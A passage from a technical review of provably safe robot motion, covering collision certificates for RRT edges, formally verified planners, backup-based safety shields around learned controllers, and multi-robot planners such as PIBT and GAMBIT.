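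Swept volumes leave out time, so two robots that use the same stretch of corridor at different times have overlapping volumes. To avoid reporting a false collision, the checker has to cut the motion into short intervals and compare the volumes within each.

Amice, Werner and Tedrake (2023) argue in *Certifying Bimanual RRT Motion Plans in a Second* that methods based on motion bounds tend to fail in tight spaces, where certification arguably matters most. If the bound is loose and the robot has only a few millimetres to spare, the method rejects a safe path. Their method looks for a certificate instead of bounding the motion. The certificate is a mathematical object that anyone can check and that proves the motion is free of collision in the model.

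### A plane that moves with the robots

The method starts from a standard theorem that two convex bodies, which have no dents or holes, are apart exactly when a plane fits between them. A plane is the set of points x where aᵀx + b = 0, so proving that bodies A and B do not touch means finding a and b that make aᵀx + b positive everywhere in A and negative everywhere in B. If a body has flat faces, only its corners need checking. Amice and colleagues split the robots and obstacles into convex pieces and look for a plane between each pair of pieces that could collide.

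Since the bodies move, the plane may have to move too. The method makes a and b polynomials in t, which runs from 0 at the start of the edge to 1 at its end. The conditions must hold throughout that range.

The positions of the robot's corners depend on sines and cosines of the joint angles, which are not polynomials. The method removes them by replacing each joint angle θ with τ = tan(θ/2). Then cos θ = (1 − τ²)/(1 + τ²) and sin θ = 2τ/(1 + τ²), so every position is one polynomial divided by another that is always positive. Multiplying by the denominator leaves the condition that a polynomial in t is never negative for t between 0 and 1.

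Take an arm with one joint, 1 m long, that swings from horizontal to vertical under a shelf 1.2 m above the joint. As θ goes from 0° to 90°, τ goes from 0 to 1, so let τ = t. The height of the tip is 2t/(1 + t²). A horizontal plane at 1.1 m separates the arm from the shelf if 1.1 − 2t/(1 + t²) stays positive. Multiplying by 1 + t² turns this into

1.1t² − 2t + 1.1 = (t − 1)² + 0.1t² + 0.1.

Every term on the right is a square or a positive multiple of a square, so the sum never falls below 0.1. This bound holds at every instant of the swing, and a reader can check the one line of algebra by multiplying out the brackets.

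A polynomial that can be written this way is a sum of squares. Some polynomials are positive between 0 and 1 but negative elsewhere, and for these the method uses a slightly more general form. If the degree is even, it looks for sums of squares λ and ν such that p(t) = λ(t) + t(1 − t)ν(t), and a similar formula covers odd degrees. By a classical theorem, every polynomial in one variable that is non-negative on the interval has such a form, with limits on the degrees of λ and ν. The search for a plane and its sums of squares is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle. The only setting to choose is the degree of the polynomials that move the plane.

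If two bodies touch at some moment, they share a point where aᵀx + b would have to be both positive and negative. No certificate exists for such a motion, so the method never wrongly reports "safe". It can wrongly report "not safe" when the bodies stay apart but the plane separating them would have to turn in a more complicated way than the chosen degree allows.

"Never" holds only in exact arithmetic, and the solver in the tests rounds its numbers. A cautious user could recheck the polynomials afterwards with separate software. *Certifying Bimanual RRT Motion Plans in a Second* reduces everything to polynomials in one variable, and *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (2024) cites a formally verified procedure for deciding questions about such polynomials.

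### Two arms and a shelf

Amice and colleagues tried the method on two arms with 12 joints in total, which start pointing straight up and reach into a shelf. The model has 246 pairs of bodies that could collide. They grew an RRT until it contained a certified path to the goal, at which point it had 105 edges. The solver looked for a certificate for every pair on every edge, a total of 25,830 problems.

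| Result for the edge | Number of edges |
|---|---|
| Certified free of collision | 31 |
| Not certified, and denser sampling found a collision | 72 |
| Not certified, and denser sampling found no collision | 2 |

The denser sampling tested 100,000 configurations on each edge that the method had not certified. Two edges remained unresolved, so the method rejected at most two safe edges out of 105. On both, all the links make very large movements, and Amice and colleagues think higher-degree planes would probably certify them.

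The planner sampled 100 intermediate points on each edge as it grew the tree. If it used those points to test for collisions, as the description suggests, more than two-thirds of the edges passed that check despite containing a collision. But the scene was deliberately tight, so this is weak evidence of how often sampling would fail in an open workspace.

Certifying the final path took 1.2 seconds of solver time on a laptop, and certifying the whole tree took 31.5 seconds, or 0.3 seconds per edge. The solver checked even pairs of bodies that were far apart, which a practical version would skip. Larger teams would need more of this skipping because they have many more pairs. With ten bodies per arm, two arms have 100 arm-to-arm pairs and four arms have 600.

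In another test, a single arm reached into a pair of shelves along two smooth paths that differed by at most 20 mm. Each path had 30 curved pieces. The method certified all 30 pieces of the safe path in 9 seconds. On the other path, it certified 28 pieces and rejected the two that hit the shelves.

The method is still too slow to replace the sampled checker inside an RRT, but a planner could search with sampled checks and certify only the path it intends to return. The method can certify any polynomial motion, so a safety layer could also apply it to a chunk of actions from a learned controller. The check takes 0.3 seconds per straight edge, so it would have to run while the robot was executing the previous chunk. The faster method of Amani and colleagues comes closer to fitting within a control cycle, since its formula takes a joint velocity and returns a time for which the robot can safely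 hold it.

Because of the change of variables, a segment that is straight in τ is slightly curved in joint angles, and the robot has to follow that curve for the proof to apply. If one joint turns from 0° to 90° while another turns from 0° to 10°, the certified motion has them at about 53° and 5° at the halfway point. A controller that interpolates the angles linearly would have them at 45° and 5°. For a part 1 m from the first joint's axis, that is a difference of 14 cm. RRT edges are usually shorter than this, so the difference is smaller.

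### What the proofs about software cover

If every path comes with a certificate, nobody has to verify the planner's own code. Only the code that builds the geometric model and checks the certificate still has to be trusted. Formal verification could cover some of this code with a computer-checked proof that it meets a written specification on every permitted input.

One motion planner already has such a proof, although it is not sampling-based. *A Formally Verified Motion Planner for Autonomous Vehicles* (Rizaldi, Immler and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner for cars built in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs. The planner chains manoeuvres from a fixed library, such as "turn left". For each manoeuvre it computes a reachable set, which contains every state the car could pass through from a given range of starting states. A chain is safe if no reachable set touches an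 obstacle and every manoeuvre ends within the range of starting states for the next.

The proof by Rizaldi and colleagues covers rounding errors, which motion planning research mostly ignores. The planner replaces each real number with a set that is certain to contain it, so rounding may enlarge the set but never excludes the true value. The proof also covers the logic of the plan. The usual way of writing "avoid the obstacle" works for a single trajectory, but for a set of trajectories it can mean only that the set is not entirely inside the obstacle, which is true even if half of it is inside. Rizaldi and colleagues corrected this by introducing a separate notation for "entirely outside".

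The planner's correctness then depends on the models of the car and its surroundings, and on the tools that turn the verified definitions into a running program. Rizaldi and colleagues acknowledge that they have to trust these tools.

Other work verifies the robot's runtime monitor instead of the planner. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, turned vague traffic rules such as "maintain a safe distance" into exact definitions and generated monitoring code from them. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* cites ModelPlex, a method for producing monitors that check whether the real system still matches its verified model. Such a monitor can detect that a proof no longer applies, but by then the robot may already be in a dangerous situation.

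*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) is a programming framework that puts a monitor around each unverified component of a robot. In the paper's drone, one monitor guards the motion planner and another guards the controller that follows the plan. The framework's compiler checks that each component has a suitable safe alternative and generates the code that switches to it. The paper proves that a drone built according to the framework's rules stays safe even if the planner has bugs. The proof assumes accurate state estimates, and the case study also assumes a complete map of stationary obstacles and no wind.

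Machine-checked proofs also exist for problems close to this one. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) adds velocity to a verified library of robot arm geometry and proves that a method for estimating a humanoid's tilt converges. *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs* (2026) proves that the programs of computer-controlled machine tools do not cause collisions, after converting the continuous motion and its mechanical uncertainties into whole numbers. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), language models wrote general plans for 12 of 13 standard symbolic planning domains, with computer-checked proofs that the plans always work. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues applied model checking (an automated search through a system's possible behaviours) to a driving planner while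 Bosch and its partners were developing it. None of these proofs covers an implementation of RRT* or the general-purpose collision checkers it calls.

The effort of writing such proofs used to be a good explanation for this gap, but that effort has fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says verification historically took years of expert effort, and reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length in its title. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction, which few teams could have written by hand.

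Even when proofs take little effort to produce, they need the right specification. A collision checker that returns "free" for every query never crashes as a program, so proving that the software cannot crash would not show that a path is safe. The useful theorem would be that whenever the checker returns "free", the shapes in the model are apart and, for an edge, stay apart throughout the motion.

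### What no certificate covers

Every certificate applies only to the shapes in the model. Amani and colleagues represent the robot by a set of spheres, and the proof carries over to the real machine only if the spheres enclose all of it, including any cables and brackets. The model must also include anything the robot is holding. Xie and Alanwar assume empty grippers in their main benchmark, and they explain that a grasped object lengthens each distance rᵢ in their bound by however far it sticks out. If the robot picks up a 30 cm bottle and the model is not updated, the certificate for its next motion does not cover the bottle.

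Objects missing from the model are another problem. In the real-robot test of *FLASH-CBF-RRT*, the robot built its map from a depth camera, so the planner certified paths against what the camera had recorded. The map would not include a cup hidden behind a box unless the software treated hidden space as occupied. It also would not include a person who walked up to the table after the robot had made the map.

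The robot may also leave the path. In Desai and colleagues' tests, a drone under a standard flight controller overshot the straight lines between its waypoints at high speed and hit obstacles. An engineer can allow for some tracking error by enlarging the robot's shape before computing the certificate, but someone has to measure how large the error gets.

A team can also leave its planned path when one robot runs late. For example, a certified plan might have B pull into the bay just before A drives past at 1 m/s. If B starts half a second late, A will be half a metre further along than the certificate assumes when B reaches the bay. Each robot may be exactly on its own line through the corridor, but their combined position is a point in the composite space that the proof didn't cover.

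Some proofs also cover the controller that follows the path. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, start from a learned planner with millions of neurons, but tools for verifying neural networks can handle only a few hundred. They therefore sample paths from the planner and train a small network to steer the robot along them. The verification tool then computes every state the robot could reach under this network. They store the paths that pass this check in a library and use them to imitate the original planner where that is safe. They tested this on simulated ground robots and quadcopters and on one real wheeled robot. The proof covers only those deviations from the path that the model of the robot's motion can produce.

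## When checking every action keeps a learned controller safe

A certificate covers one motion, but a learned controller may propose a new action ten times a second, so a safety layer needs a rule for accepting actions that still works after hours of driving. Checking that each action's resulting motion is collision-free is not enough for any robot that cannot stop instantly.

### States from which every continuation collides

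Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable Collision States*, gave that name to states from which a robot will eventually hit something whatever it does next. Robot A in the corridor was in such a state when it was 20 cm from B and needed half a metre to stop.

At low speeds, inevitable collision states hardly extend beyond the obstacles themselves. But stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed makes the region of these states in front of a wall four times as deep. If a robot has no momentum, its only inevitable collision states are the collisions themselves, as LaValle notes in *The region of inevitable collision*. Basic RRT* assumes a kinematic model, which describes a robot without momentum. The planner's collision checker is therefore a sufficient safety test only for robots that can stop instantly.

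Computing all the inevitable collision states is infeasible because it would mean considering infinitely many plans of infinite length, as Bekris explains in *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States*. A safety layer doesn't need the whole set, because finding one escape is enough to prove a state safe. The layer can therefore try a short list of standard manoeuvres, such as braking as hard as possible. If none of them works, it treats the state as unsafe, even though another manoeuvre might work.

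An escape maneuver has to avoid every obstacle at once. Bekris describes a faster method that works out the dangerous states for each obstacle separately and then combines them, but it can misclassify an inevitable collision state as safe. For example, a robot in a corridor between two approaching vehicles can back away from either one but not from both.

### The induction argument

Call a backup trajectory valid if it is collision-free along its whole length and ends in a state where the robot can safely remain forever. If nothing else moves, the simplest such end state is standing still without touching anything, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out. The safety layer then works as follows:

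1. The robot starts at rest, touching nothing. Staying put is its first valid backup.
2. In state x, the controller proposes an action u. The layer uses a model of the robot to predict the next state x′ and looks for a backup that starts from x′.
3. If it finds one, and the checker passes both the motion from x to x′ and the new backup, the robot executes u and the layer stores the new backup.
4. Otherwise, the robot executes the next piece of the old backup. What remains of it is a valid backup from the state the robot reaches.

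Steps 3 and 4 both bring the robot to its next decision without a collision and with a valid backup. The robot also starts with a valid backup, so it has one at every decision and never collides.

The condition on the end state is essential. Suppose a backup only had to be collision-free for three seconds. After one refused action, 2.9 seconds would remain, and after thirty refusals in a row the backup would run out, perhaps with the robot heading for a wall. Bekris makes the same criticism of an older criterion called τ-safety, which guarantees only that the robot will not collide for τ seconds.

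*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives a proof of this kind in a few lines, assuming nothing about the learned controller. The proof covers the robot's state only at discrete time steps, so the layer also needs a continuous check, such as one based on motion bounds, to rule out collisions between steps.

### Two robots braking head-on

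Suppose two robots approach each other head-on at 1 m/s. Each action lasts 0.1 seconds, and the backup is to brake at 2 m/s². A robot that holds its speed for one more action travels 0.1 m, and then needs v²/2a, or 0.25 m, to stop. That makes 0.35 m for each robot, so the layer should accept the action only if the gap between them is more than 0.70 m. If they start 1 m apart, the layer decides as follows:

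| Time | Gap between the robots | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.00 m | Accept |
| 0.1 s | 0.80 m | Accept |
| 0.2 s | 0.60 m | Refuse, and both robots brake |
| 0.7 s | 0.10 m | Both robots are at rest |

When the layer refuses the third action, it already has a backup for the current state because it had to find one before accepting the second. Braking takes 0.50 m, and the robots have 0.60 m available.

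A kinematic model in which the robots stop instantly would accept any gap over 0.20 m. If it accepts an action at a gap of 0.30 m, the robots are 0.10 m apart when the action ends, and both are still moving at 1 m/s. Even if they brake immediately, they collide with each moving at about 0.9 m/s.

The required gap depends heavily on speed. At 2 m/s, each robot needs 0.2 m to complete the action and 1 m to brake, so the gap between two robots must exceed 2.40 m.

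### What the argument assumes

The layer needs a model of the robot's dynamics that is accurate enough to predict, or at least bound, the next state and the braking distance. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, 0.70 m is too short a distance to stop in. The checker must also be sound, meaning that it never approves a motion that causes a collision.

The layer also needs a limit on how obstacles can move. If each robot in the head-on example has its own layer that treats the other robot as stationary, each layer accepts any gap over 0.35 m. Both layers therefore accept a gap of 0.40 m, but 0.1 seconds later the robots are 0.20 m apart and together need 0.50 m to stop. The 0.70 m rule works only if both robots brake, so teams need joint backups.

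Finally, the layer must finish its check before the current action ends. This is the easiest condition to satisfy, because the layer can treat an unfinished check as a refusal. Bastani suggests doing this by having the robot use its backup if the check runs out of time.

### A failed search causes a stop, not a crash

The induction argument does not require the search for a new backup to succeed, so a randomised planner such as RRT* can run it. Unlucky samples can only make the safety layer refuse an action needlessly.

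For example, suppose a continuation always exists but the planner finds it in time for only 90% of decisions. At ten decisions a second, the layer refuses about one action a second. Each refusal makes the robot brake for 0.1 seconds, which slows it by 0.2 m/s, and the learned controller takes over again as soon as the layer accepts an action. The robot's motion would be jerky but safe. Completeness therefore helps by reducing unnecessary refusals.

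Mistakes by the checker are more serious. If it wrongly passes a colliding backup once in every 10,000 checks, a robot making ten decisions a second stores a bad backup about every 17 minutes. Most of these do no harm, because the layer usually replaces the backup before the robot needs it. But if the robot has to brake while a bad backup is stored, it has no protection.

If the planner is randomised, the safety layer must store the whole backup trajectory, not just the fact that one exists, because a new search might fail when the robot needs to escape.

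The robot will execute only a short piece of the chosen path before the next decision, so a planner that builds a tree of possible motions needs a backup only from the end of that piece, not from every node. Bekris describes earlier work with Kavraki that similarly reduced how many of the tree's states the planner had to prove safe.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani's method, model predictive shielding (MPS), uses a fixed backup policy instead of searching for a backup. It simulates one step of the learned policy followed by up to N steps of the backup policy, and accepts the action if the simulated robot safely reaches a rest state. The backup policy combines a recovery policy, which brings the robot close to rest, with a simple feedback controller that holds it there. The recovery policy can be an unverified neural network because MPS simulates its result before accepting each action.

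Bastani tested MPS on a simulated cart that must roll right while balancing a pole. In the original 200-step runs, the learned policy kept the pole up without the shield. When Bastani lengthened the runs to 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy was in an unsafe state almost all the time, while the shielded one stayed safe throughout. Without the recovery policy, the shielded cart was safe but hardly moved. The guarantee for the holding controller strictly applies only to polynomial dynamics. The cart's dynamics are not polynomial, so Bastani used a close approximation and acknowledged that the theorem does not cover this case.

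Real robots also face random disturbances, so simulating one future is not enough. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani, Li and Xu (2021) simulate many futures with random disturbances and accept an action only if the backup works in all of them. They used 59 futures per decision. If the backup would fail in at least 5% of possible futures, the chance that it works in all 59 is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

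This guarantee covers only a single decision. If the limit is 5% per decision, the limit on total risk reaches 100% after 20 decisions, or two seconds of driving, and the guarantee becomes useless even though the real risk is probably much lower. Bastani and colleagues also prove a version that covers an unlimited run by allowing less risk at each successive decision, but this requires more and more simulations. By their formula, keeping the total risk within 5% takes about 4.2 million simulated futures for the hundredth decision alone. They expect practical systems to use a constant number of simulations and accept the weaker guarantee.

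The statistical version was much faster than its predecessor, robust MPS. At the 5% level, it took 0.39 seconds per step on the cart task, compared with an estimated 57 seconds. At the 1% level, it took 3 seconds, compared with about 33 minutes. Even 0.39 seconds is too slow for a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds, because every check would time out and count as a refusal.

In another task, a simulated bicycle had to pass two obstacles. The learned policy alone had an accident in nearly every run. With the shield it had none, but in about half the runs it stopped and made no further progress, probably because an obstacle was in the way. Bastani and colleagues also tested a bicycle that sensed its surroundings with a laser scanner. The shield required this bicycle to be able to stop within the area it could currently see, which protects it from obstacles hidden around a corner as long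 as they are not moving.

### Letting a planner choose the way out

A robot that brakes in front of an obstacle will stay there if its policy keeps outputting actions that would drive it through the obstacle. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) address this by calling a planner when the safety layer rejects an action. The planner searches for a short sequence of actions that makes progress on the task while keeping the original backup available from every state along the way. If the search fails, the robot uses the original backup.

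Banerjee and colleagues call for a planner that is probabilistically complete and asymptotically optimal, and name RRT* as one option. These properties support a theorem that, as the number of samples grows without limit, the reward lost during recovery shrinks exponentially with the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The theorem concerns performance, not safety. They tested Monte Carlo tree search instead of RRT*. It explores a tree of action sequences and spends most of its effort on promising branches. The results support the general design but are not direct evidence about RRT*.

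Across eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the shield with the planner overrode the learned policy about 21 times per run, compared with 90 times under ordinary model predictive shielding. In the hardest tasks, the goal was inside two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. The ordinary backup policy kept pushing the robot back out of the first opening, and in one version the robot never got past it in most runs. With the planner, the robot learned to pass through both openings.

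The method needs a perfect deterministic model, and planning took an average of 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code. If the two robots in the head-on example held their speed for 0.4 seconds while the planner ran, the gap they need would grow from 0.70 m to 1.30 m. They could avoid this by braking while they wait, but would lose some of the progress the planner is supposed to provide.

In *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2021) have the learned policy choose the parameters of a short plan, such as the speed to reach, and every plan ends with the robot at rest. Before the robot runs, they compute a set that contains every place it could be while following any of these plans, allowing for tracking error. While it runs, the safety layer takes the part of the set that belongs to the chosen plan and checks whether that part overlaps any obstacles.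 If it does, the layer samples other plans and uses the safe one closest to the policy's choice. If it finds none in time, the robot continues its previous plan, which ends in a stop.

Using RTS is close to using a sampling-based planner as the safety layer, but RTS samples whole plans instead of building a tree. Shao and colleagues compared RTS with the same learning method without a safety layer, and with an earlier planner that uses similar sets but needs a hand-tuned route planner above it. Each result comes from 500 simulated runs among stationary obstacles.

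| Task | Controller | Reached the goal | Stopped safely | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on an obstacle course | Learned, with RTS | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Car on an obstacle course | Learned, no safety layer | 82.4% | 0% | 17.6% |
| Car on an obstacle course | Hand-tuned planner | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Drone in a tunnel | Learned, with RTS | 83.4% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Drone in a tunnel | Learned, no safety layer | 0% | 0% | 100% |
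| Drone in a tunnel | Hand-tuned planner | 76.2% | 23.8% | 0% |

Without the RTS safety layer, the drone learned to crash quickly because its reward function penalized every moment in the air. RTS intervened in 3.3% of cases for the car but 90.6% for the drone. The drone's success with RTS therefore owes a lot to these interventions and does not show that the learned policy could fly well. RTS was fast enough for these tasks, taking an average of 0.058 of the 2 seconds allowed for the car and 0.22 of the 1 second allowed for the drone.

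The safety theorem for RTS assumes that the precomputed set contains everything the robot might do. Shao and colleagues estimate the tracking error by simulating extreme cases, and their argument that these are the worst cases uses a simplified model of the actuators. The guarantee would fail if the error were larger in some intermediate case that they did not simulate.

### Backups that let the robot get on with its task

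MPS accepts an action only if the robot can switch to its backup immediately afterwards. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, explain why this is too cautious. A robot crossing a road might be unable to get back to the kerb it left but have plenty of time to reach the other side. They compare MPS with a method called gatekeeper, which simulates the learned policy for several lengths of time, each followed by the backup, and accepts the longest safe combination. Since one of these combinations can be the one MPS tests, gatekeeper accepts everything MPS accepts and sometimes more. The induction argument still works, with the policy's simulated actions now forming the first part of the stored trajectory.

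One of their simulations is much like the corridor with a bay. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s has to drive down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly comes through at 3 m/s. The robot's backup is to drive into a side pocket and stay there. Under MPS, it retreated to the pocket every time the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. Under gatekeeper, it hid once, let the obstacle pass, and then drove to the goal. It followed its normal controller on 87.5% of steps under gatekeeper, compared with 55.3% under MPS. Testing the possible switching times in parallel took 1.3 milliseconds on average, about as long as MPS took.

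The normal controller in this test was a simple formula, which the layer could easily simulate for ten seconds. A policy that acts on camera images would be harder to simulate, because the layer would need to predict the images too. Policies that output actions in chunks partly avoid this problem, since their next few actions are already known.

Other recent work varies the backup or the model. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes MPS as a simulation-based version of a predictive safety filter, which finds the backup by optimisation and changes an unacceptable action as little as possible. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallback policies in parallel so that the robot can, for instance, swerve when braking would not work. Its developers tested it on a real rover among pedestrians and on a real quadrotor among virtual moving obstacles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning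 via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the robot's dynamics from data and estimates their uncertainty, which reduces the need for a known model. It still assumes that the designer can supply a backup controller and a set of states in which that controller keeps the robot safe. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) criticises the MPS family for a similar requirement, since these methods need a description of the safe states before they can plan a way back to them.

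### When stopping is not safe

Braking is the usual backup because a robot that has stopped among stationary obstacles stays safe. But many robots work where stopping is unsafe or impossible. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. In the head-on example, if B never brakes, A will be hit however early it stops.

One option is to use a different backup. Bekris describes having aircraft circle within a limited region, and matching the velocity of a moving obstacle so that the gap stops shrinking. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, describes a planner for dense urban traffic that follows its intended trajectory only while a second trajectory, branching off the first, leads to states that are safe indefinitely. These backups work only if the layer can predict the traffic. Matching the speed of the car in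 front does not help if that car brakes harder than the layer's predictions allow for.

Another reply is to settle for a weaker guarantee. Fraichard treats the safety of self-driving vehicles as a matter of levels, and one modest level guarantees that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. This is still useful around people, because someone who walks into a stationary robot is less likely to be badly hurt than someone hit by a moving one. It also requires knowing less about how other things move. Suppose a person can approach at up to 1.6 m/s. A robot with the same speed and brakes as in the head-on example needs 0.6 seconds to finish its action and stop. In that time, it travels 0.35 m and the person travels up to 0.96 m. If the layer accepts the action only when the person is more than 1.31 m away, the robot will have stopped before they can touch.

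A stronger guarantee may not be possible. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* concludes that safety among moving obstacles generally cannot be ensured forever, although it achieves this in two special cases. Shao and colleagues guarantee safety only in static surroundings because other agents may act maliciously.

Sampling-based planners also have a more useful role in the layer because of this objection. If braking is enough, a short formula can supply the backup without a search. But if B keeps coming down the corridor, A has to get into the bay before B arrives, and finding such an escape in a cluttered building requires motion planning.

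## Experiments with teams of robots

A safety layer for one robot always keeps a stored plan for stopping. In a team, these plans must also be safe when robots carry them out at the same time, because the floor one robot needs for braking may be where another is heading. Researchers first used a planner for this in grid worlds, where stopping takes no distance.

### One cell at a time

In multi-agent path finding, robots occupy the cells of a grid. At each time step, every robot moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays where it is. Two robots collide if they enter the same cell or swap cells. A learned policy for this problem usually takes a robot's surroundings as input and outputs a probability for each of the five actions. Because each robot picks its action separately, two of them may try to enter the same cell.

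Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019), in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*, introduced a planner that assigns moves without such conflicts. It is known as PIBT, and it plans only one step ahead:

1. The robots choose in order of priority. A robot's priority grows with the time since it last received a goal.
2. Each robot reserves the cell it likes best among those that nobody has reserved yet.
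3. If a robot that has not chosen yet is standing in that cell, it inherits the first robot's priority and chooses next. It may not swap places with the robot that is pushing it.
4. If the pushed robot finds a cell, both robots move. If it finds none, it stays put, and the robot behind it has to try its next-best cell. This is the backtracking.

Priority inheritance matters when a third robot is involved. Suppose robot A needs to enter the cell occupied by C, and C's only way out is a cell that B also needs to enter. If B has higher priority than C, B takes that cell and C is left blocking A. Priority inheritance prevents this by passing A's priority to C, so the planner chooses C's move before B's and C gets out of the way.

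The "stay" action guarantees that PIBT always finds an answer. If every robot stays where it is, no robots collide, so at least one valid assignment exists at every step.

Okumura and colleagues also proved that every robot eventually reaches its goal if any two neighbouring cells lie on a loop of at least three cells. The number of steps this takes is at most the greatest distance between two cells multiplied by the number of robots. On an open grid of 32 by 32 cells with 100 robots, that is 62 × 100, or 6,200 steps. The corridor with a bay contains no loops, so the theorem doesn't cover it. PIBT would still keep the two robots there from colliding, but might push them back and forth.

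### What PIBT did for learned policies

Early learned policies used a cruder shield that made any robot whose move would cause a collision wait. A waiting robot can block another, which then has to wait too, and a whole crowd can get stuck. In *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search*, Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced this shield with PIBT and used the policy's probabilities to decide the order in which each robot tries its actions. They did not retrain the policy, a neural network called MAGAT. The table gives the share of test problems solved on a 32-by-32 map with scattered obstacles.

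| Robots | MAGAT, colliding robots wait | MAGAT with PIBT | PIBT alone | LaCAM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| 200 | 0% | 59% | 83% | 100% |
| 300 | not reported | 0% | 55% | 100% |

Both shields prevent collisions, so the improvement is entirely in how often the robots arrive. PIBT also takes very little time to run, with one call for 200 robots taking 0.05 milliseconds in a fast implementation.

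The last two columns show results without the learned policy. PIBT alone, which ranks moves by the exact distance to the goal, did better in crowded scenes than PIBT with the policy. LaCAM, which uses PIBT inside a search over the positions of the whole team, solved every problem. Veerapaneni and colleagues accept that classical planners will probably outperform learned policies on grids like these. They see a use for learned policies where exact distances are unavailable, and found that LaCAM's routes became far longer when they added random errors of up to 7% to its distances.

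Later work has largely adopted the shield. *Work Smarter Not Harder* (2024) found that simple imitation learning with PIBT outperforms large-scale imitation learning. *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) uses the shield as the standard way to turn a policy's probabilities into moves.

In *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026) tested five learned policies with PIBT as a safety layer. PIBT often helped, but it made one policy worse at its task in mazes with few robots. That policy takes its own recent actions as an input. When PIBT overrides an action, the recorded history no longer resembles the training data, which may explain the drop.

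Their own policy shows why success rates are a poor measure of safety. With 192 robots in a simulated warehouse, it solved 94% of the problems, but the robots attempted an average of 1,175 collisions per run. The simulator replaced each attempted collision with a wait, and real robots would have needed another mechanism to do this. On another type of map, with 64 robots, replacing half of the messages between robots with noise raised the average number of attempted collisions from 219 to 821.

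Researchers disagree somewhat about whether PIBT needs a central computer. Vyaltsev and colleagues left PIBT out of their main comparison partly because the usual version is centralised. Okumura and colleagues say that robots can run it among themselves, since only those within two cells of each other can interfere. But interference passes from neighbour to neighbour, so in a dense crowd the whole team may have to agree.

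### When staying put is not an option

In grid worlds, robots are assumed to be able to leave their cells at once. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that this assumption fails for robots that must turn before they drive. PIBT may assign robot A the cell that robot B is about to leave, but if B needs the next step to turn, the cell is still occupied when A arrives.

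Vyaltsev and colleagues met this problem when they ran their policy on three small wheeled robots in a maze. At each step, they had all the robots turn, wait until the last one had finished, and then drive forward together. They also removed the other robots from each robot's local obstacle map, because the navigation software would otherwise have steered around a neighbour that was about to move. This worked in their trials, but it also removed a backup safeguard against collisions. The robots are 17 cm wide and the cells 30 cm, so a robot whose neighbour fails to move will hit it after 13 cm.

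Momentum makes the problem worse, since a robot at speed can't choose to stay where it is. *db-LaCAM* (Moldagalieva, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) adapts PIBT to such robots by letting it choose among motion primitives, short precomputed motions that the robot can physically perform. A higher-level search looks further ahead, and the combination planned for 50 simulated robots in 20 seconds. But this version of PIBT sometimes finds no valid assignment. An offline planner can then backtrack and try another branch, but a team that is already moving can't.

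### GAMBIT

GAMBIT, a system by Jain, Moldagalieva and colleagues, fills this gap with stored stopping trajectories. It is the closest existing case of a multi-robot planner working as a safety layer around a learned controller. Each robot is a disc or sphere with a radius of 0.25 m and holds each acceleration it chooses for 0.1 seconds. On a floor, it can choose from nine accelerations (zero, or 2 m/s² in one of eight directions), and in the air it can choose from 27. The planner chooses among these fixed motions and does not sample configurations or grow a tree, so it is not RRT* or a related algorithm.

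As Jain and colleagues describe it, the layer goes through the following steps every 0.1 seconds:

1. For each robot and each acceleration, it computes a stopping trajectory, in which the robot accelerates for one step and then brakes as hard as it can until it is at rest. It discards any acceleration whose stopping trajectory hits an obstacle.
2. It puts the remaining accelerations in a random order, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so that the policy's favourites usually come first.
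3. The robots choose in turn. A robot may take an acceleration only if its stopping trajectory avoids those of all the robots that have already chosen.
4. The layer then looks at the robots that have not chosen yet. If the new trajectory would run into the stored backup of one of them, that robot has to choose next, as in PIBT. If it cannot find a suitable acceleration, it uses its backup, and the first robot must try something else.
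5. A robot that runs out of accelerations executes the next piece of its own backup.

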